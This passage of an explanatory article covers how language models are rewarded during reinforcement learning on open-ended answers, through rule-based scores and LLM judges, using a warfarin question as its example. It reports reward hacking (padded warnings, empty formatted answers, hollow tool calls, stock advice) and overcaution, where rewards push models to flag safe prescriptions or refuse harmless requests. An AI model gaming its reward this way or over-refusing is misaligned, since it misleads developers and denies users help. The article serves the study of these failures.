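# Intrinsic signals and LLM-judge rewards in training language models for open-ended answers

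## How open-ended answers are scored in training

When a language model is trained on open-ended tasks, no single check can determine whether an answer is good. Developers score the answers with intrinsic signals, judge rewards, or the sum of the two. An intrinsic signal comes from a fixed rule, such as a test of whether the answer follows a set format. A judge reward comes from a second language model that reads and assesses the answer.

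A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from the text so far. It first learns these probabilities by predicting the next token in a huge body of writing, and then from examples of instructions and good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes its own answers. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that answers with high rewards become more probable. The reward is the algorithm's only measure of a good answer, so training does not directly encourage qualities that the score leaves out.

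### From rewards to an update

Most experiments with rewards for open-ended answers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of proximal policy optimization that needs fewer computing resources. The older method trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares each answer's reward with the average.

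Because the policy samples its tokens at random, the answers in such a group differ. DeepSeek's researchers drew 64 answers to each question. Later work on open-ended tasks makes do with fewer: Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, drew 16, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, drew eight. Each answer *i* in a group of *G* receives a reward *r*<sub>i</sub>, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

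$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7, so the differences are 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. Their squares average 0.02, and the square root of that, about 0.141, is the standard deviation. Dividing the differences by it gives advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

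The algorithm then applies each answer's advantage to every token in it. The first answer's advantage is positive, so its tokens become more probable in that context, while the last answer's is negative, so its tokens become less probable. The two middle answers have zero advantage, which leaves their tokens' probabilities unchanged (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update, and a penalty keeps the policy near a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage. The process then repeats with new prompts.

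The advantages depend only on differences in reward within the group, so adding 0.3 to all four rewards would not change them. Shrinking the gaps proportionally would not change them either. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 also give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a trivial or accidental difference in score can affect the policy as much as a large one. Some researchers change the divisor for reasons like this. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, but this reduces the influence of hard prompts on which only one or two answers succeed. In *MedGuardBench*, a study of models that check prescriptions, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) divide by the spread across the whole training batch.

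If all four answers earn 0.7, every distance is zero and so is the standard deviation, so the formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantages to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and the rewards from that group have no effect on the policy. This happens whether the four answers are all excellent or all bad. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these cases "zero-variance prompts".

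Groups in which every answer gets the same reward can make up most of a training run if the reward is coarse. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares eight reward formulas on the same 6,000 answers, sampled in groups of six and assessed by the same judge. A pass-or-fail formula gave all but 21 answers (99.65 percent) a reward of zero, so at most 21 of the 1,000 groups can have contained a difference to learn from. A formula that rose in proportion to the judge's score gave 62.2 percent of the answers a reward above zero. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which studies rewriting search queries for document retrieval, reports unequal rewards in 44 percent of groups under a reward with several parts, against 6.5 percent under a binary one. These figures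 explain much of the appeal of graded rewards with several parts, but they don't show that the differences in reward reflect answer quality, since random rewards would also differ from answer to answer.

### Tasks with and without an answer key

Maths problems suit this scheme well. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reasoning model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler could check the answer. The reward was the sum of this accuracy score and a score for correct formatting, equally weighted. The model might reach the solution by an inelegant route, but whoever set the problem mostly wants the right answer, which a single comparison can check.

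A request for advice or an explanation has no single correct answer to compare a reply against. Several different answers may all be good, and one answer may meet part of the request and miss the rest. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) treats this difficulty as central to open-ended training. An answer key can list facts that a good reply should contain, but not every good reply or every way a reply with all the right facts can still go wrong. Medicine and science are the usual examples, and most of the experiments come from these two fields. Both have plenty of settled facts, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) classes them among the domains that lack the kind of automatic checks used in mathematics.

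Even a perfect correctness check would leave some decisions open. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or a certain length, and that verifying an answer does not determine how much any of these should count. Deciding how much they count is a side issue in mathematics but most of the problem in open-ended work.

### A question about two medicines

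Take an assistant that answers questions from patients. A person who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. Khosravi and colleagues use the same pair to show why safety depends on the patient: 400 mg of ibuprofen is fine for a healthy adult and dangerous for someone on warfarin. The developer has three firm requirements. The assistant must look the pair up with an interaction-lookup tool before it replies. It must use a set format: a direct answer, a list of warnings and a next step. And it must name four warnings:

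- the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding;
- black stools, vomiting blood or unusual bruising call for urgent medical help;
- the person should not take ibuprofen before speaking to the doctor or pharmacist who manages the warfarin;
- many cold and flu remedies also contain ibuprofen or a similar drug.

A fixed rule can score each of the three requirements. A parser, a program that splits text into its expected parts, can check the format. The tool log shows whether the policy called the lookup tool and with which two drug names. A program can compare the warnings in the answer with the prepared list, and an answer that names three of the four has a *safety recall* of 0.75. These scores are *intrinsic signals*, which a fixed rule computes from the answer, its tool log and a prepared answer key, without using a model as a judge.

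Medical projects already train on rewards of this sort. The reward in *Incentivizing Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning for Post-Arrival Emergency Care Prediction* (2026) is a weighted sum of three terms: one for valid format, one for a correct prediction together with the right choice of functions, and one for function calls that run successfully without exceeding a set number. Khosravi and colleagues reward a model for correctly judging whether a prescription is safe and for flagging the right risks from 17 categories, including drug interactions, bleeding and kidney impairment. The model marks each category true or false, so a program can compare its answers exactly with the key. The patient's question calls for free prose, which is harder to match because "your blood may not clot properly" and "this can cause bleeding" could both express the first warning.

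Suppose two answers both call the tool, keep to the format and name all four warnings. One says that warfarin slows clotting and that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining, so a small bleed there may become a large one, and advises the person to ask the pharmacist for another painkiller. The other scatters the warnings through a page about knee exercises, scolds the person for asking, and concludes that a single tablet is probably harmless because both drugs are so common. Both answers get full marks on all three signals. They differ in clarity, relevance, soundness of reasoning and tone, but no fixed rule of the kind just described measures any of these, so someone has to read the answers to judge them.

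Training runs produce far too many answers for people to read, so developers use a language model, the judge, to assess them. A *judge reward* is any reward derived from the judge's assessment. The judge may give one overall mark or use a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for one prompt, and mark each criterion as met or unmet. A rubric for the warfarin question might give a weight of 5 to "explains why the combination is dangerous" and a weight of 2 to "avoids unexplained medical terms". Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey the method in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* and say that a rubric should have explicit wording, an organised structure, criteria independent of one another, and criteria that different evaluators can check with the same result.

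Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, with some items tagged "Hard Rule" and others "Principle". The tags mark priority, and a hard rule may still need a judge. One hard rule requires exactly five artifacts, which a program could probably count, but another requires the answer to convey intrigue and mystery, which a program could not check.

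Either kind of score can invite *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. On the warfarin question, the policy could raise its safety recall by listing every warning it has seen for either drug, burying the four that matter. *VTool-R1* (2025) reports a case from training models to answer questions about charts and tables using image-editing tools. The models stopped using tools when incorrect use was penalised, and when successful calls were rewarded, they made calls that counted as successful but contributed nothing to the reasoning.

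The similar term "intrinsic reward" has other meanings in the literature. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, use it for a model's confidence in its own output, or for the agreement among several of its answers. They trained a small model on four confidence measures, and its answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to roughly 1,000 or fewer at step 100, because short answers earned higher certainty scores. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists a method that uses the term for variety among the answers. An intrinsic signal instead depends on the answer, the log and the key, so the same answer would earn the same score however unsure the model was.

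### From human comparisons to rubrics

Researchers first scored open-ended answers with learned rewards. According to Lambert, Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing programs in 2017 on people's choices between pairs of short clips of play, and researchers began applying the idea to language models in 2019. People compare two answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer, and reinforcement learning raises the predicted preference. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, in this way, with comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic then used a language model to make many of the comparisons, guided by written principles. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more and one from an AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI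 data has low noise and high bias. A weakness of reward models, according to Gunjal and colleagues, is that they overfit to superficial features such as length and formatting.

Rules could replace the reward model on tasks with an answer key. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a verification function gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Two months later, DeepSeek used rules for its reasoning tasks and avoided learned reward models there, having observed that they are prone to reward hacking in large training runs. Open-ended tasks still needed some form of judgement. Chen and colleagues count Rule Based Rewards, a safety method from 2024, among the early rubrics made of yes-or-no items. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as the reward for GRPO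 in medicine and science, treating a single correctness check as the special case of a rubric with one criterion. Large developers appear to have adopted rubrics too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. The DeepSeek-V4 report describes rubric-guided training data and a judging model for tasks that are hard to verify. The reports often document these practices only in part.

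## Scoring format, tool use and safety recall by rule

Before training with the three intrinsic signals, the developer must prepare a template to score format, a list of correct calls to score tool use, and a list of points the answer must include to score safety recall.

### Format

The parser looks for the required parts in the required order, and the rule returns one of two values:

$$r_{\text{format}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every required part is present and in its place} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

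An answer to the warfarin question that stops after the warnings, without the next step, scores 0. Systems that use tools also need a check like this, because a program has to find a tool call in the text before it can run it. In *ToolOmni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to search a very large collection of tools and use what it finds. The model must put its searches, tool calls and final answer between separate pairs of markers, and each phase of the work earns a format score of 0 or 1.

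A format score does not depend on what the formatted parts contain. In one small experiment, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters was trained with GRPO on 100 grade-school maths problems. The prompt asked it to reason step by step and put the final number between two markers. The reward depended only on the markers, so a wrong number received the same reward as a right one. Over 100 training steps, the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while the share with the right final number fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of both changes had happened by step 20, when the shares were 0.967 and 0.060.

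When the reward instead depended only on whether the right number appeared somewhere in the answer, accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.335 and correct formatting fell from 0.390 to 0.062. A third run combined the two scores, with weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, and improved both accuracy (to 0.325) and formatting (to 0.838). Each figure comes from a single run of a very small model, so the size of these changes may not carry over to larger models. The task was also mathematics, where anyone with the answer key can see a drop in accuracy immediately. A policy that learned to write three well-formed but empty sections about warfarin would get the same perfect format score, and there would be no accuracy score to show that the sections were empty.

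### Tool use

The tool-use signal compares the policy's logged calls with reference calls in the answer key. ToolRL, Qian and colleagues' method for teaching models to call tools, has a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score between −3 and 3. The correctness score depends on how far the policy's calls overlap with the reference calls in tool names, parameter names and parameter values. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) train on the same two scores to study reward weights that change during training.

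A common measure of overlap between two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$\text{overlap}(P, K) = \frac{|P \cap K|}{|P \cup K|}$$

Here *P* is what the policy wrote and *K* is what the key contains. Suppose the key for the warfarin question has one call to the interaction-lookup tool, with "warfarin" as the first drug and "ibuprofen" as the second. The policy calls the right tool and fills in both parameters, but enters "naproxen" as the second drug. The tool names and parameter names overlap completely, and one of the two values matches. If the developer gives one point for the tool name, one for the parameter names and one for each value, the call earns three points out of four. Rescaled to a range from −3 to 3, the score is 6 × 0.75 − 3 = 1.5. If the policy had also called a weather tool, the overlap of tool names would have dropped to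 one half, because the extra name increases the denominator. Partial credit gives GRPO differences to learn from, but a call that looks up the wrong drug, and is therefore useless for this patient, still earns most of the points.

Where the model has to find its tools first, the key can list the tools it needs. Huang and colleagues compute

$$R_{\text{retrieval}} = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{format}} + \alpha_2\, r_{\text{recall}} \cdot r_{\text{kept}}$$

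where *r*<sub>recall</sub> is the share of the needed tools that the policy's searches turned up and *r*<sub>kept</sub> is the share of those that it went on to select. If a task needs four tools, and the policy finds three and selects two of them, the product is 0.75 × 0.67, or about 0.5. Because the two shares multiply, a policy that finds every tool and then discards them all gets nothing for its search. After training, the model ranked the needed tools slightly better than the best rival retriever did, at 80.4 against 77.8 on a standard 100-point ranking measure, although the comparison covers the whole training method and does not isolate the reward. For the final answer the researchers gave up on rules, which they considered too rigid for open-ended tasks, and had a reward model decide whether it was correct.

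Some requests need no tool. *PReMind* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant that looks at a photograph and can look up stored facts about the people in it, such as an allergy or a heart condition. Each training request is labelled by whether it needs a lookup. The reward adds 0.1 for the right decision, subtracts 0.1 for an unneeded lookup and subtracts 0.2 for skipping a needed one. After training, the assistant made about 93 percent of the needed lookups, up from about 67 percent, but its rate of unneeded lookups rose from 5.8 to 21.4 percent. The larger penalty for skipping a needed lookup favours this trade-off, as do other parts of the reward that give credit for using the stored facts.

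### Safety recall and precision

Safety recall is a simple fraction:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{required points named}}{\text{required points}}$$

Scoring by recall alone encourages padding, because an extra warning can raise the score but never lower it. An answer that names three of the four warfarin warnings and no others scores 0.75, while one that includes all four in a list of 30 scores 1.0.

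The usual counterweight is precision, the share of the warnings in the answer that belong on the list. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The short answer has a precision of 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.75 / 1.75, or 0.86. The long one has a precision of 4/30, about 0.13, and an F1 of 0.24. F1 therefore reverses the order of the two answers. But it treats a missing warning and an unnecessary one almost alike, even though a patient who never hears about the bleeding risk is worse off than one who reads an unneeded line about drowsiness.

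All of this assumes that the list is right. In medicine, a model often drafts the list from reference works and people check part of it. Khosravi and colleagues gave Claude the Drugs.com and DrugBank documents for each of 87 drugs and had it write 5,001 patient cases with their risks, using only constraints that appear in the documents. Five medical students then reviewed about a tenth of the cases. The policy earns points for reproducing any errors that remain after such a review.

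The program must also detect when an answer makes a required point. Text matching is unreliable for this because it can miss points that are present and match points that are absent. Oh and colleagues used it to detect personal facts that their assistant had mentioned unnecessarily, and checked two matchers on 40 answers. The strict matcher, which required an answer to cover 75 percent of a fact's wording, made no false matches but found only 47 percent of the facts present. The loose matcher, which required 50 percent, found 82 percent of the facts, but about one in ten of its matches was false. In a safety-recall reward, the strict matcher would deny credit to many good paraphrases and so push the policy towards the exact wording of the key. The loose matcher would give some answers credit for warnings they never gave.

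### A reward for naming medication risks

The true-or-false flags that Khosravi and colleagues use for their 17 risk categories avoid the matching problem. Their reward for the flags and the safe-or-unsafe verdict adds up four terms:

$$R = 0.5 \cdot [\text{verdict correct}] + \gamma\, C + B - \Omega$$

- *C* is the credit for naming the right risks. In most cases it is 1.5 times the F1 score over the flags marked true. If the prescription is safe and the model flags nothing, F1 counts as 1. Where a case tests a single decisive risk, the model gets 1.5 for setting that flag correctly, plus half the F1 score over the other flags.
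- γ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0.25 if it is wrong, so a model cannot earn much by naming risks and then declaring the prescription safe.
- *B* adds 0.2 for a complete set of flags, and 0.3 for getting both the verdict and the decisive flag right in one of the three categories where that model was weakest before this training.
- Ω subtracts 1.0 for calling an unsafe prescription safe, 0.3 for every false flag, 0.3 if the verdict contradicts the flags, and up to 0.1 for excessive length.

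One record in the data describes a 72-year-old man who takes warfarin and daily aspirin. The answer key lists two risks, drug interaction and bleeding. A model that answers "unsafe" and flags exactly those two gets a reward of 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 2.2. If it flags only the interaction, F1 falls to 0.67 and the reward to 1.7. If it flags both risks and four irrelevant ones, F1 is 0.5 and the false flags subtract 1.2, so the reward is 0.25. Answering "safe" with no flags gives −0.8.

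The researchers added the penalties for missed unsafe cases and false flags after an initial run in which recall of unsafe cases dropped and the model began marking categories indiscriminately, which they call "shotgun" flagging. They set all the weights by hand, using only training and validation results.

They tested the reward on 12 models that had already learned the task from worked examples, using 729 cases about drugs that the models had not trained on. The table shows five of the 12 models. Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe prescriptions the model caught, the false-positive rate is the share of safe ones it wrongly called unsafe, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. Each cell shows the percentage before and after training with the reward.

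| Model | Unsafe recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4 → 95.5 | 24.6 → 12.9 | 87.4 → 91.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.6 → 97.6 | 13.4 → 12.0 | 91.8 → 93.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 → 98.8 | 3.7 → 12.8 | 91.5 → 93.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 96.3 → 98.4 | 16.9 → 28.3 | 90.0 → 85.6 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 95.3 → 98.4 | 15.4 → 40.1 | 90.1 → 79.9 |

Recall rose in ten of the twelve models, but the false-positive rate rose in seven. Accuracy improved in eight and fell in four. The same formula with the same weights halved one model's false-positive rate and more than doubled another's. Khosravi and colleagues attribute the difference to the models, some of which tended to block too much from the start. The reward may also contribute. One false flag on a safe prescription scores −0.1, 2.3 below the right answer, while missing the warfarin case scores 3.0 below a perfect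 answer. A model that cannot tell safe cases from unsafe ones therefore scores slightly higher on average by answering "unsafe".

The gains were clearest for risks that take several steps to work out, such as a penicillin allergy that makes a related antibiotic dangerous. On Qwen3-8B, the F1 score for allergies and adverse reactions rose from 43.7 to 68.7. The penalty for false flags seems to have discouraged the models from naming rare risks at all. Qwen3-8B's score for tobacco fell from 16.7 to 0, though only eight test cases involve that risk. A supervised method without a reward also did well. It trained the models to write out their evidence for each category before setting the flag, and lowered the false-positive rate in nine of the 12.

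Precision matters in evaluation as well as in the reward, because a model can score well on recall while flagging many irrelevant hazards. On records of real patients, Khosravi and colleagues' main measure is the share of known hazards that a model names, with no deduction for irrelevant ones. The trained models did well on it, but they flagged several categories per patient, and only 27 to 41 percent of their flags were right.

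### Penalties for false alarms and generic advice

A policy can also protect its score by giving generic advice that is never quite wrong. "Call for help and stay still" is a passable reply to many photographs of an injured person, so a policy can learn to give it without using the photograph. Oh and colleagues designed the hazard part of their reward to discourage this. An adequate action specific to the scene adds 0.06. Generic advice subtracts 0.03, failing to address the hazard subtracts 0.08, and explicitly harmful guidance subtracts a further 0.15. When a request involves no danger, the assistant loses reward if it labels the request unsafe or gives a specific warning without grounds. A language model decides which of these cases applies, so this part of the reward is not an intrinsic signal, but a developer could use the same scale with a rule.

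The policy learned to use stock phrases despite the scale. After the first phase of training, the assistant told people to stay still in 20.5 percent of the 337 test answers where the scene did not call for it, up from 1.8 percent before training. Some of those people needed to be moved. In a second phase, the researchers penalized stay-still and emergency-call phrases that did not fit the scene by 0.2, and restricted a bonus to answers that opened with an action specific to the scene. Unfounded advice to stay still fell to 6.8 percent. Unneeded advice to call the emergency services, which had risen from 41.7 to 74.0 percent in the first phase, fell only to 69.7 percent.

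When the penalty was raised from 0.2 to 0.3, the share of needed memory lookups that the assistant made fell from 93 to 75 percent, and the share of answers that both dealt with the hazard and used the right personal fact fell from 28.6 to 21.4 percent. These results come from single runs, which the researchers present as a test of sensitivity near the chosen setting. Even with the chosen penalties, the trained assistant labelled harmless requests as unsafe more often than the model it started from.

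### Counting true statements

Safety recall depends on a closed list. A developer without one might count the true statements in an answer instead, whatever they are about. FactGRPO, a method by Xilun Chen and colleagues for making long answers more factual, does roughly this. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce it along with four other methods. They give its reward as

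$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda_{\text{len}} \log(1+S) + \lambda_{\text{llm}}\, J$$

where *T* is the number of factual claims in the answer, *S* is the number that the evidence supports, and *J* is a language model's score for relevance. An answer whose reasoning breaks the required format gets −1. The formula is a fixed rule, but its inputs come from automatic claim extraction and a comparison with retrieved evidence.

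The first term resembles precision, with 1 added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Because of the added 1, an answer containing only true claims scores higher when it has more of them. Four true claims score 4/5, or 0.80, and adding six true claims about something else raises the score to 10/11, or 0.91. Amatya and colleagues confirmed that the reward for biographies rose with the number of claims that were supported but irrelevant to the prompt. The relevance score was meant to prevent this, but the term for supported claims outweighed it.

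It is less certain whether the policy learned to exploit the weakness. Amatya and colleagues describe the result as reward hacking and found irrelevant claims in 36 percent of the biographies that their FactGRPO model wrote. But that is at the low end of the 36 to 46 percent range for methods that produce long answers. FactGRPO also made fewer claims per biography than the untrained model, 25.4 against 27.6. On a second set of prompts, however, removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision by 15 points, more than for any other method, which supports the reward-hacking description. The reproduction used only a tenth of the original training steps. The formula plainly rewards padding, but these runs do not show that training on it increased padding.

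FAITH, another of the five methods, went to the opposite extreme. It trains on short questions, and its reward accepts any reply that is contained in the reference answer. When asked for a biography, the trained model made an average of 0.6 claims. It had the highest precision of all the models tested because it said so little, but the lowest combined score for precision and recall.

### Checkable content from reference answers

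Writing a list of required points for every prompt is slow, which limits safety recall to narrow subjects. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the list automatically from good example answers. Its method, RLVRR, averages an answer's content and style scores.

To prepare the content score, GPT-4o-mini reads the question and a reference answer and writes down the key points that a reply must address. For each key point it then picks out keywords from the reference, each of one or two words. Together the keywords make up about 15 percent of the reference text. During training a program finds the same keywords in the policy's answer, keeping their order and any repetitions, and compares the two sequences:

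$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence for key point } m}{\text{length of the longer of the two sequences}}$$

*M* is the number of key points. A common subsequence is a series of keywords that appear in the same order in both texts, though other words may come between them. Suppose the reference explains the first warning with the keywords "warfarin", "ibuprofen" and "bleeding", in that order. An answer with the order "ibuprofen", "bleeding", "warfarin" shares a subsequence of two keywords and scores 2/3. An answer that keeps the original order but then writes "bleeding" three more times shares all three keywords, but its sequence is six keywords long, so it scores 3/6. Repeating a keyword therefore lowers the score. When there are several reference answers, the program takes the best match for each key point. Jiang and colleagues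 use three reference answers and report that this improves results.

To score style, GPT-4o-mini writes short Python functions that test measurable properties of the reference, such as its length or use of headings, and gives each function a weight. The style score is the total weight of the tests the answer passes. Jiang and colleagues apply both sets of checks to the reference answers and discard a prompt if its reference scores below 0.7 on both. Reinforcement learning then uses only the stored keywords and functions, with no further calls to GPT-4o-mini, and takes 0.71 percent more computing than training on random numbers.

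Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen models on 10,000 prompts and tested them on five benchmarks of open-ended instructions. Starting from the 3-billion-parameter base model, RLVRR averaged 31.1, compared with 28.8 for a leading learned reward model, 28.3 for a GPT-4o-mini judge with a checklist, and 23.8 for BLEU, an older measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. The order was the same at 7 billion parameters, where RLVRR averaged 39.8, the reward model 37.3 and the judge 37.2. The gap between RLVRR and BLEU suggests that the choice of words to compare matters a great deal. RLVRR's average was only 0.6 points higher at the smaller size, and 1.3 at the larger, than that of models trained to imitate ten times as many reference answers. The imitating models did better on some of the benchmarks, although Jiang and colleagues say that RLVRR "substantially" outperforms them. Several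 of the benchmarks use language models as judges, so the results show that these rules can produce answers that such judges like, which is weaker evidence than approval from people.

The method can miss dangerous errors when used as a safety check. For example, "Taking warfarin with ibuprofen does not cause bleeding" contains all three keywords in the right order, so it would get full marks for that key point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the content score captures tone implicitly, but a keyword match can capture tone only where it depends on those few words.

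### Costs, repeatability and blind spots

A rule always gives the same score to the same answer, while scores that depend on models are less stable. When Amatya and colleagues ran their claim extractor twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Replacing the model that graded short answers changed up to a third of the grades on one benchmark. GRPO can turn such accidental differences, which a fixed rule does not add, into large advantages.

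People can also trace a rule's mistakes to their source. If an answer loses points for a missing warning, a developer can check the list, the matching pattern and the sentence that should have matched, and correct whichever is wrong. Oh and colleagues corrected 19 of their matching patterns this way before final training, then applied the same patterns to every model they compared. Khosravi and colleagues could respond to indiscriminate flagging by adding one penalty because the reward already counted flags.

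But neither kind of repair lets the rule score something that nobody wrote a check for. The medication models explain every verdict, and the reward never assesses whether the explanation is sound. A model can flag the right two risks for the man on warfarin, explain their causes incorrectly, and still earn the full 2.2. Khosravi and colleagues suspect that this kind of omission held back progress on dosage, where the reward checks the final flag but gives no guidance on the numerical reasoning behind it. Most of the answer to the patient's question about ibuprofen is explanation, which such a reward would leave unscored.

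## Scoring quality with a language-model judge

A judge can rate an answer as a whole, pick the better of two answers, or mark an answer against each criterion in a rubric. GRPO learns only from differences between rewards in a group, so the judge's scores have to vary within the group, and better answers have to score higher.

### One overall rating

The simplest judge reward is a single number. Gunjal and colleagues use it as a baseline. GPT-4o-mini reads the prompt and the answer and gives a rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. In another version, the judge also receives a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. This method takes one call to the judge per answer and needs no written criteria. But the judge has to determine what matters in an answer, for example one about warfarin, and apply the same standard to every answer.

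Some judges use only a small part of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models rate solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. The GPT-OSS judges spread their ratings across the range, while the Qwen judges rated most solutions close to 10. Changing the wording of the prompt moved the GPT-OSS ratings up or down but hardly changed the order of the solutions. Such shifts do little harm in GRPO, which ignores a change that affects all answers equally. Clustered ratings do more harm, because the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets a 10.

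*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compares scoring with ranking on descriptions from a reinforcement-learning environment with known true rewards. The stronger of two judges gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs tied. When it ranked the descriptions in a group instead, only 2.7 percent of pairs tied, and the ranking agreed better with the true rewards. The stronger judge was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the weaker one at ranking, but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring.

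### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge that compares two answers needs no scale. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, use comparisons as the reward in MOSAIC, a method for training tool-using agents to act safely. The policy attempts each task four times. GPT-4o then sees two complete attempts, including the reasoning and the tool calls, and picks the safer and more appropriate one or declares a tie. An attempt earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its reward is the sum over its opponents:

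$$R(t_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(t_i, t_j)$$

In one group from training, the user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy. An attempt that found and read a research paper among the available files won two comparisons and tied one, for a reward of 2.5. A refusal won two and lost one, for a reward of 2. A general answer that looked nothing up got 1, and a list of frequency ranges got 0.5. The average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.79, so the advantages from these comparisons are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Because the refusal's advantage is positive, this group would make refusing more probable, even though the request was harmless and the judge's instructions favoured helping in borderline cases.

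The judge was also inconsistent. The attempt that read the paper beat the refusal, and the refusal beat the general answer, yet the general answer tied with the attempt that read the paper. Adding up the points still produces a ranking. Each comparison is worth one point in total, so the four rewards always sum to six, whether the attempts are all good or all bad. The average reward therefore cannot show whether the policy is improving. MOSAIC's full reward also includes a bonus of up to 2 points for well-formed output and a penalty for turns longer than 400 tokens.

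Comparing every pair of *n* answers takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 calls to the judge, while giving each answer an overall rating takes *n*. For 16 answers, that is 120 calls compared with 16. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) instead computes rewards for long-form writing from a tournament among the answers to a prompt.

To measure the benefit of the extra judge calls, Agarwal and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that labelled each attempt "appropriate" or "inappropriate". The resulting agent followed malicious instructions planted in tool results in 44 percent of tests, compared with 33 percent for the agent trained on comparisons. It also refused fewer harmful tasks, 79 percent compared with 87 percent, but that difference was within the range of six repeated MOSAIC runs. Because the judge in this experiment used only two labels, the results cannot show that comparisons work better than a ten-point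 rating.

*Judging the Judges* reports a closer test on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On a sample of 1,000 conversations, the untrained model scored 0.266. Training on GPT-4o-mini's comparisons raised the score to 0.312, and training on its ratings raised it to 0.296. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge, comparisons gave 0.306 and ratings gave 0.317. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, comparisons lowered the score to 0.172, while ratings raised it to 0.310. Comparisons seem to work much better with some judges than with others.

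Comparisons do not prevent ties either. In MOSAIC's training, the share of pairs the judge rated equal rose from about half to about three quarters by step 50, as the policy's attempts became more alike. In one run, the judge also preferred the first attempt it read about 60 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues randomise the order, so this bias favours no attempt on average, but it adds noise to the reward.

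### Marking a rubric

With a rubric, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the decisions. Zhang and colleagues use this version, which allows negative weights for things an answer should avoid:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k z_k}{\sum_{k} \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of criterion *k*, and *z*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The denominator is the sum of only the positive weights, so a perfect answer scores 1.

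Take the two answers to the warfarin question that got full marks from every fixed rule. One explains the danger clearly. The other rambles about knee exercises and concludes that a single tablet is probably harmless. A short rubric separates them:

| Criterion | Weight | Clear answer | Rambling answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains why the combination is dangerous | 5 | met | unmet |
| Suggests asking about another painkiller | 3 | met | unmet |
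| Avoids unexplained medical terms | 2 | met | met |
| Suggests that a single tablet is harmless | −4 | unmet | met |

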